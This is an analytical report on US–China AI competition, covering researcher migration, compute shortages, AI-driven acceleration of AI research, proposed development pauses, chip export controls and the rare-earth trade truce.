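DeepSeek shows how far a Chinese company can get with people trained at home. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to trace the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five major papers. Of the 201 whose career records they found, 111 (55%) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had belonged to an American one at some point. Most of the 49 had spent just one year in the United States, and only 15 were still there by 2025.

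The two researchers updated the study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, in June 2026, after DeepSeek had published its papers on V3.2 and V4. The number of authors had grown to 356. Of the 271 with known careers, 145 (54%) had been only at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had American ties, and most of them were now in China. How long they had stayed in the United States did not predict whether they went home.

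The studies probably overstate the American ties. Many Chinese researchers' names are identical in the Latin alphabet, so a catalogue can merge their records. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel-cell manufacturer, as well as ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. These are unlikely former employers for people who build language models. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a foreign degree.

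If OpenAlex's records do mix up some of these people with others, more than 55% of DeepSeek's authors trained entirely in China. That would weaken Zegart and Johnston's argument that the United States trains researchers and then loses them, but strengthen their argument that China no longer needs American universities to produce researchers who can work at the frontier.

### How many are leaving the United States?

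Most established Chinese researchers in the United States have stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 people from MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and were then working in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Allowing for the small sample, the true share who stayed is probably between 79% and 92%, close to the historical rate of about 90% for Chinese doctoral students.

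The ten who went to China included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023 after earning a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Two others took leading AI roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities. A few departures can matter a great deal. Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent in 2025 is a more recent example.

The Economist found a larger change. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Both findings can be right, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who already had positions in the United States in 2019, while The Economist's sample includes recent graduates and people who studied in other countries. The 28% may overstate how many go home, because a researcher who returns to a Chinese university keeps publishing, while one who joins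 OpenAI may no longer appear among NeurIPS authors.

About 900 Chinese scientists and engineers left the United States in 2010, and 48% of them went to China, according to ICAS's *Coming Home*. In 2021 about 2,600 left, and 67% went to China. Annual moves to China therefore rose from about 430 to more than 1,700, but these figures do not separate AI from other fields.

### What the 89% fall counts

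The 2026 AI Index reports a much larger change, stating that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. However, the chart that Stanford HAI published with this claim shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), not arrivals alone, and the chapter measures mobility the same way.

The net flow of researchers and inventors into the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These appear to be monthly averages over 12 months, so the United States would still have gained about 310 people that year. It already had about 220,000 of the researchers and inventors in the dataset.

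The numbers come from Zeki, a company that tracks 658,000 people who have contributed to AI research, data or models. Zeki covers 21 countries but not China, according to the appendix to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The 89% is evidence that the United States is attracting fewer people overall, but it doesn't measure how many are moving between the United States and China.

Part of the fall may reflect less movement everywhere, because departures are declining as well as arrivals. The most recent figures are also the least reliable, because people often update their online profiles months after they move. Until they do, Zeki assumes they are still in the last place they listed.

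### Visas, pay and travel permits

American policy has made the United States less attractive to Chinese students and researchers. The Economist cites funding cuts, uncertainty over visas and growing suspicion of their loyalties. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to institutions in China. ICAS cites a survey in which science and engineering students were about equally divided between planning to stay in the United States and planning to return to China. A decade earlier, 87% stayed. The comparison is imperfect because the survey measured students' plans, while the earlier figure measures what students did.

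China has also become more attractive to researchers. Its Qiming Plan, which recruits them from abroad, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), generous research grants and help with housing. Early-career researchers who had moved back told The Economist that the strong job market, interesting work and being close to family outweighed the drawbacks. Some complained of long hours and fierce competition at Chinese companies, and some still thought the United States had the better research environment.

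Beijing is making it harder for its best AI researchers to leave. Rules that took effect in September 2026 allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Since early 2026, the authorities have also restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

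In late September Bloomberg reported that Beijing had extended the limits to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need permission for even a short trip abroad (summarized in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026). Officials had become more worried about losing people and technology after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up, for $2 billion. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

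The travel limits will probably keep some senior researchers in China, but they could also make recruitment harder. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home must now consider that they, and perhaps their family, might lose the freedom to travel if they succeed there. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious people may respond by leaving China early in their careers, before anyone considers them strategically important.

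### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues that the competition is mainly about the conditions that produce talent, not about chips or subsidies. DeepSeek's record supports part of this argument, since people trained in China brought the company close to the frontier. But whether more talent could put China ahead depends on how large an experiment it takes to test each new idea.

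Suppose a developer employs 500 researchers, and each proposes ten experiments a year. The developer can run

experiments a year = the smaller of (researchers × proposals each) and (chip-hours available ÷ chip-hours per experiment)

The researchers' proposals set a limit of 5,000. The table gives the limit set by chips for two developers, one with 50,000 H100s for research and one with 850,000. The larger figure is about half the computing power OpenAI could use at the end of 2025. The Ascends that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia would equal about 80,000 H100s.

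| Size of each experiment | Limit with 50,000 H100s | Limit with 850,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 chips for a week | 326,000 | 5.5 million |
| 520 chips for a week | 5,000 | 85,000 |
| 10²⁵ operations, at 25% of rated speed | 39 | 660 |

Even the smaller developer has far more chips than its staff can use for small experiments, so doubling the number of researchers would double the number of these experiments. Many useful ideas start as small experiments, including about half of the pretraining innovations that Barnett studied. China's large supply of researchers is an advantage in this kind of work, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to use it. At October's prices in mainland China, a server with eight H200s cost almost as much as nine annual Qiming salaries.

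The advantage mostly disappears for experiments that use 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the training run in the earlier example. Each experiment would occupy all 50,000 of the smaller developer's chips for more than nine days, so that developer could run 39 a year whether it employed 500 researchers or 5,000. The larger developer could run 17 times as many. Developers cannot avoid such large experiments altogether, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

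More people would still help the smaller developer choose what to test. With 1,000 researchers, it could pick the best 39 ideas from 10,000 proposals instead of 5,000. If idea quality were normally distributed and the developer could judge it perfectly, the chosen ideas would be about 8% further above average. The gain would be greater if a few ideas were worth far more than the rest. In practice, researchers cannot judge ideas perfectly, and much of their judgement comes from working on large training runs.

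A long chip shortage could therefore reduce the supply of the researchers China most needs. Some Chinese researchers are reportedly thinking of leaving model training because they have too little computing power. Returning researchers would bring experience from American companies, but they would share the same limited supply of chips. If AI takes over most of the designing and coding of experiments, research will depend less on the number of human researchers and more on the number of chips available to run AI researchers.

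## If AI speeds up AI research, does the leader pull away?

AI that speeds up AI research will probably widen the American lead in ability. It could also lengthen the lead in months, because the AI doing the research runs on chips that China is short of. The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, whose models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did in the year and a half before. Chinese developers could keep up if they got equally good research tools at about the same time. A long American pause would also help them, but the delay Anthropic announced in November is far too short to matter.

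### How a lead in months becomes a lead in ability

Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI. A better model speeds up research, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research again. No company has reached the full version, in which models build their successors without people. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes the usual reasoning that the first company or country to get that far would have an unassailable lead.

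How far other developers would fall behind depends on when they speed up too. Suppose a Chinese developer is seven months behind an American one, and the American developer doubles its pace. The table shows their positions a year later.

| When the Chinese developer doubles its pace | Gap in ability (months of progress at the old pace) | Months since the American developer was at the same level | Months needed to reach today's American level |
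|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 19 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Seven months later, on reaching the same ability | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| At the same time | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the middle case, the Chinese developer is still seven months behind, but developers now make as much progress in seven months as they used to make in 14. The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which usually rises about 14 points a year, would grow from 8 points to 16. If the Chinese developer never speeds up, the time it needs to catch up almost triples, but the backward-looking gap that most analysts publish rises only from 7 months to 9.5.

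If both developers double their speed at once, the gap in months halves, because the follower needs half as long to reach the leader's current level. That could happen if American companies sold their best research tools to everyone immediately. They sell some of these tools, including Claude Code, but their staff can use a new model well before it goes on sale, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. Chinese developers therefore get the best tools late unless they steal them.

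### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

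The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. METR found that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. At 1.4 times the old pace, a seven-month lag would equal about ten months of progress at the old pace, instead of 14.

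METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that reason is sincere, Anthropic thinks competitors could copy part of the speed-up.

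Anthropic's figures also suggest that AI is speeding up AI research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The company also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree.

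AI may have begun to speed up AI research before outsiders could see it. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day, and some analysts concluded that China had caught up.

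### What Chinese companies have shown

Chinese developers have the same ambition. Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted in March that models' "self-evolution" would dominate the field in the coming year, according to Chow. Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI, according to Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026). The company wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies have also published a five-stage plan for AI that improves without human intervention (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026).

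These are plans and opinions, and no Chinese company appears to have published measurements like METR's. Public scores show no obvious acceleration. Kimi K3 was no better than the existing Chinese trend predicted, and Moonshot's scores have been rising at about the usual American pace. But public scores are a weak test because they leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone could also suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Its unreleased models rule that out, but outsiders have no comparable data from China.

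Chinese developers keep naming computing power as the constraint. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that on 6 December MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model only 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest obstacle to building it. Yan also claimed that a redesign had raised M4's efficiency to 55 times its level two months earlier. Even if that is right, MiniMax was still short of chips.

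### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one tends to take more work. Whether progress accelerates depends on how that extra work compares with the extra speed that each improvement brings:

time to the next improvement = research effort needed ÷ speed of research

Suppose the first improvement takes six months and each later one takes twice as much work as the one before. If every improvement triples the speed of research, the next ones take four months, then 2.7, then 1.8. After 16 months the leader has made five improvements, and a follower seven months behind has made one. If every improvement raises the speed by only 50%, the intervals lengthen to eight months, then 10.7, then 14.2, and the follower is never more than one improvement behind.

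METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The speed-up surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who models the effects of automation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The doubling already implies a very large gain in researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) estimates how large. More training compute also contributes to progress, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before to account for the doubling. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of the work done, so AI must have multiplied that work by four to nine. Allowing for the easy ideas that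 researchers have already used up, Cotra estimates about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Diminishing returns slow the leader more than a follower, because the follower is looking for ideas that someone has already found. Papers, job changes and distillation pass on some of those ideas. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang is among those who regard self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. On that view, American companies would gain no decisive advantage from reaching it first.

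### Why chips could matter more than before

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that when AI writes and debugs code in hours instead of days, the pressure moves to chips, power and clean data. Greenblatt's model of research expresses the same idea:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

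If AI makes a company's researchers ten times as productive but its chip supply stays the same, the company progresses about 3.5 times as fast. A company with equally productive researchers but a tenth of its rival's research compute progresses about 35% as fast as the rival.

That disadvantage grows once AI supplies the labour, because AI researchers need chips too. If two companies use equally good models and divide their chips in the same way, a company with a tenth of the compute has a tenth of the labour as well:

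rate of progress = 0.1^0.55 × 0.1^0.45 = 0.1

If AI fully automated research, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute would make discoveries at a tenth of its rival's rate instead of about a third, and China's large supply of human researchers would no longer help much. This calculation relies on an untested assumption about how the rate of discovery would scale with compute under full automation. It also applies only to original discoveries, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier on a tenth of the compute partly by copying. They could also reduce the disadvantage by running AI researchers more efficiently, which the memory savings in DeepSeek V4 should make easier.

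Some of Anthropic's speed-up may have come from more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Allowing for that reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. If Tadepalli is right, a Chinese company using an equally good model would get only part of the benefit unless it could also expand its research compute.

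### What if American companies slow down?

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

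The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the two-to-three-day estimate is slightly too low. OpenAI had a model roughly level with Anthropic's best in November, so even a complete halt at Anthropic would not have stopped the American frontier from advancing.

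Waiting periods could have a larger effect. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's figures are median delays if companies apply the waiting period throughout the acceleration.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
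|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

If only American companies observed the longer waiting period, a nine-month lead on the way to automating white-collar work would shrink to between four and five and a half months, and a six-month lead would almost disappear. The rule could also backfire if companies sold new models during the waiting period, since Chinese developers could then use them for research before those companies did.

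If American progress stopped completely, China would still need most of a year to catch up. If Moonshot's scores kept rising at 13.8 points a year, they would reach Claude Fable 5.2's 174 around the end of September 2027, ten months from now. On scaling01's trend line, Chinese developers as a whole reach only 161 in March 2027, and at the same rate they would reach 174 in about February 2028. Both dates may be too early, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from and are losing access to rented chips.

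Few people in the American debate want to slow down alone for that long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate with Beijing, but to resume as slowly as it safely can if China seems determined to race. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead.

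If both countries slowed down equally, the gap would stay about the same. President Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs, but China's short record of their meeting adds little detail. Four days before the outcome of that meeting became public, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slower development.

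### Forecasts of who leads

Few forecasters have published a probability that China will take the lead. Sentinel's 73% forecast for March 2027 is only that Chinese developers will have reached an ECI score that an American model passed 11 months earlier.

The projection by scaling01 is still the most favourable to China. In it, Chinese models lead the Artificial Analysis index from late 2027 but never lead the ECI. It predates the autumn's American releases and the new limits on rented chips, and it does not account for the possibility that research accelerates in one country first.

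Forecasts of automated AI research suggest that late 2027 could be a bad time to be several months behind. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress implies superintelligence within a year. Both extrapolations depend on trends that have lasted only months. Mowshowitz puts the present acceleration several months ahead of the timeline in the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

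China could also catch up by agreement. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public, which lets dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier. The scenario is a recommendation as well as a forecast, and it would require American companies to give up the secrecy that now protects their lead.

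## Do tighter controls make it less likely that China overtakes?

Tighter controls probably make it less likely that China overtakes, at least until about 2030. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimates that strict enforcement would give the United States 12 times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027. It would have seven times as much if those companies could rent chips through American cloud providers. By 2030 much more would depend on how many chips China makes for itself, and critics argue that the controls lead it to make more.

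### The two positions

Supporters of tighter controls, including Anthropic, regard compute as the main American advantage, because the country with the most can train the strongest models, serve the most users and run the most experiments, including those that make models more efficient. CNAS (2025) argued that these benefits would reinforce one another, and that the capability gap should widen as the controls took effect. Supporters also think time is short, because AI may soon do most AI research. The country with more chips at that point could gain a permanent lead, so chips sold to China before then would do the most harm to the American position. According to Rhodium Group, supporters also argue on safety grounds that American developers can slow down without falling behind only if something slows China down too.

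Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known critic of tighter controls. He and others who share his view expect AI research to speed up gradually, with no brief window in which a lead becomes permanent. They argue that withholding chips makes China build its own sooner, while selling them keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which Washington could later use as leverage. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* describes a related worry that broad restrictions weaken American companies without any measurable security gain. Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese buyers will use the chips to compete. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports the warning that American companies could finance the Chinese AI that replaces them.

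Both companies would profit from the policy they recommend. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers, and it can get chips more easily when Chinese companies cannot bid for them. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed chip sales to China in one quarter. Huang owned about 3.61% of the company when he resigned, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS.

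The revenue argument is weaker during a chip shortage. While Nvidia can sell all its chips in other countries, losing Chinese customers costs it little. That would change if demand in those countries fell.

### How large is the American advantage?

No single figure covers the compute of both countries, because analysts count different things. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had almost 1.9 million H100-equivalents within its borders at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips but not those that Chinese companies rented abroad. An essay by feruiloba puts the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about 75% and China's at 15%. If that performance is measured with 16-bit numbers, it equals only about 920,000 H100s for the United States and 190,000 for China. OpenAI alone had more than that US figure by the end of 2025, so the essay's source must be old or incomplete.

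Rhodium Group estimates that the compute installed in the United States is about six or seven times the compute available to Chinese firms in any country, and that the ratio will be similar in the near future. This probably understates American companies' advantage, because they also have data centres in other countries. The gap between individual developers can be wider, as it is between Anthropic and MiniMax.

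### Rhodium Group's scenarios to 2030

In Rhodium Group's first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that has Chinese customers rent chips from the large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for Nvidia's H200. Each scenario has two outcomes, depending on whether China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. The table shows the American advantage, with Chinese compute as a percentage of American compute in brackets.

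| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip growth | 2030, strong Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 7 times (14%) | 5 times (20%) | 3 times (33%) |
| Strict enforcement, no H200 licences | 12 times (8%) | 17 times (6%) | 5 times (20%) |

Policy matters most in 2027, when Chinese companies would have about 42% less compute under strict enforcement than under the cloud deal. This is because much of the compute they use is American, and Chinese factories cannot expand fast enough to replace it.

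By 2030, Chinese chip factories have had time to grow. If total American compute is the same in every case, strong growth adds compute equal to 13% to 14% of that total under either strict enforcement or the cloud deal. Access to American chips adds about as much. Strong growth more than triples Chinese companies' compute under strict enforcement, because they have few other sources, but raises it by only two thirds under the cloud deal. With weak growth and strict enforcement, the American advantage keeps rising after 2027, because American companies keep adding newer chips and Chinese companies can add little compute.

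The table can also be used to test the claim that controls backfire. Suppose Chinese chip growth would be strong with strict enforcement and weak without it, which is the worst case for supporters of controls. Under strict enforcement, the United States would then have five times as much compute as China in 2030, the same ratio as under the cloud deal with weak growth, and its advantage in 2027 would have been much larger. Controls would leave the United States worse off by 2030 only if they raised Chinese production above Rhodium Group's optimistic case, although the larger Chinese industry would continue to grow after that.

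Epoch AI's projections suggest that strong growth is unlikely. Even in Epoch's most favourable case, Huawei's output in 2030 would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's in 2028. Annual output and installed compute are different measures, but it is hard to see how China could reach 20% of America's installed compute mostly with its own chips.

A larger compute advantage widens the capability gap less than proportionally. If effective compute grows 12.5-fold a year, strict enforcement would add about two and a half months to China's lag in 2027, and two and a half to six months in 2030. These estimates assume that both countries use the same share of their compute for training.

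Tighter controls have a larger effect on overtaking. With a third of American developers' compute, Chinese developers would need methods three times as efficient to draw level, which equals a little over a year of progress that nobody else could use. With a seventeenth of the compute, they would need three years of such progress.

Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably settle between its two scenarios, the cloud deal and strict enforcement, because fear of retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House prevent it from committing to either. The November 2026 rule on remote access already has elements of both. It restricts foreign data centres but still lets Chinese companies rent capacity in American ones (Stan 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*). If they move their business there, the result will be closer to the cloud deal.

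### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

China's effort to become self-sufficient in chips is much older than the controls of October 2022. The government published a national plan for integrated circuits in 2014 and started an investment fund with $26.1 billion, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*. The plan's goal was for China to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Huawei's CANN software also predates the controls by four years.

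Earlier American restrictions had crippled Huawei's chip development, but in August 2023 the company surprised analysts with a phone containing a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, as Wilse-Samson recounts in *High Technology Competition*. The consultancy Yole says China has been building an independent chip industry faster since the trade dispute began, according to RealClearWire (2025). Yole expects China's share of world foundry capacity to rise from 21% to 30% by 2030, but that share includes capacity for older kinds of chip that are no use for training frontier models.

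The clearest effect of the controls has been to increase demand for Huawei's chips. Few companies would choose its Ascends if they could freely buy Nvidia's chips, yet Huawei has more orders than it can fill. Much of the money it earns from Ascends might otherwise have gone to Nvidia, and Huawei can spend it on developing better chips.

But demand alone does not produce chips. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory and SMIC lacks EUV machines, largely because of other parts of the same controls. The backfire argument is therefore much stronger against restrictions on finished chips than against restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are meant to limit computing power for AI, not chipmaking itself. By that standard, China's ability to make millions of accelerators matters more than whether it can make one advanced phone chip.

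The United States has tried something close to the critics' alternative, allowing sales of American accelerators to China while restricting the tools China needs to make its own. China discouraged purchases of the H20 and then blocked most H200s. If Chinese regulators block American chips whenever Huawei needs customers, Nvidia cannot make China dependent on its chips by offering to sell more. Chinese officials were willing to allow some H200s for training only, but such sales would strengthen Chinese models without taking much business from Huawei.

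That does not prove the critics were wrong in 2022. Years of American restrictions had given Beijing good reason to distrust American suppliers by the time the H200 went on offer, and Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. With no controls, Alibaba and ByteDance might have bought so many that Huawei struggled to find customers. But both companies would have had far more compute in the meantime.

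### Rare earths and the trade truce

China can also respond by restricting its own exports. Its best weapon is rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in electric motors, phones and missiles. China mined 61% of the world's major rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The dispute over these metals has become closely tied to the one over technology:

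- April 2025. Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Treasury & Risk (2026) describes its restrictions that year as retaliation for President Trump's tariffs.
- September 2025. BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company that listed companies owned by 50% or more.
- October 2025. China announced much wider controls ten days later, as Cui notes in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. They covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths and included a 50% ownership rule, which Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) considers a direct response to the American one.
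- November 2025. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and China suspended its October controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2025). China also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. But it did not announce any change to the April licensing rules, as Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls Certain Critical Minerals Related Items* points out.
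- June 2026. China stopped exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American organisations after Washington restricted several Chinese companies. One was MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States, according to Daily Sabah's *China adds US rare earth, other firms to its export controls list*.

The Busan deal shows how retaliation could help China in AI. Washington suspended a rule that would have made it harder for blacklisted companies to buy American goods through subsidiaries. If China can use rare earths to get one control suspended, it may be able to get others suspended the same way.

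The truce now lasts until 10 January 2027. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold until that date, and China announced a matching two-month extension on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

A week later the remote-access rule tested the truce. Stan describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November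 it extended the suspension to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

Washington therefore closed a major source of Chinese compute without losing the truce, at least so far. Beijing may be saving its response for the next negotiation. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but left their disputes over AI chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They are due to meet again in Miami in December, where analysts expect them to extend the truce again. China is already applying some pressure, since rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025 (AsiaOne, 2026, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*).

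China's export controls on rare earths can also backfire, by encouraging the United States to become self-reliant. The US government has put $400 million into MP Materials and confirmed $1.6 billion for another producer, USA Rare Earth. Even so, China keeps its leverage for years. Bloomberg Intelligence expects production outside China of the two main magnet metals to grow 4.4-fold between 2024 and 2030, but still forecasts a 36% shortfall, according to Global Rift.

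### Have the controls worked so far?

Some critics think the controls have already failed, because Chinese models are only months behind. Their best example was DeepSeek's R1. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes their argument that efficient models like R1 disprove the assumption behind the controls, that frontier AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated the G7 countries and their partners dominant in chips and cloud computing but only level with China in AI models.

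A gap of months is weak evidence that the controls have failed, though, because the frontier moves so quickly that even a large shortage of compute sets a country back only months. A sevenfold shortfall should put China six to 12 months behind, depending on how fast algorithms improve. The measured gap has mostly been near or below the low end of that range, and distillation could be part of the reason it isn't larger.

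The controls also had large holes, since Chinese companies could buy H800s legally, get other chips from smugglers and rent more abroad. The small gap in July 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what strict controls would achieve.

The gap has widened so far, as CNAS forecast. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best Chinese model was about four months behind when DeepSeek released R1 and nine to ten months behind in December 2026. But this does not prove that the controls widened the gap. During the same period, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and American companies had begun to block distillation. The index also had no scores for the newest Chinese models, so it may overstate the gap.

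Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing, as ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* recognises. If AI takes over most AI research in 2027 or 2028, strict controls would help the United States when its compute advantage mattered most, and new Chinese factories would open too late to make a difference. If progress stays gradual into the 2030s, Huawei and its suppliers would have time to expand in a market that the controls helped to create, and Washington would then have much less to withhold from China.
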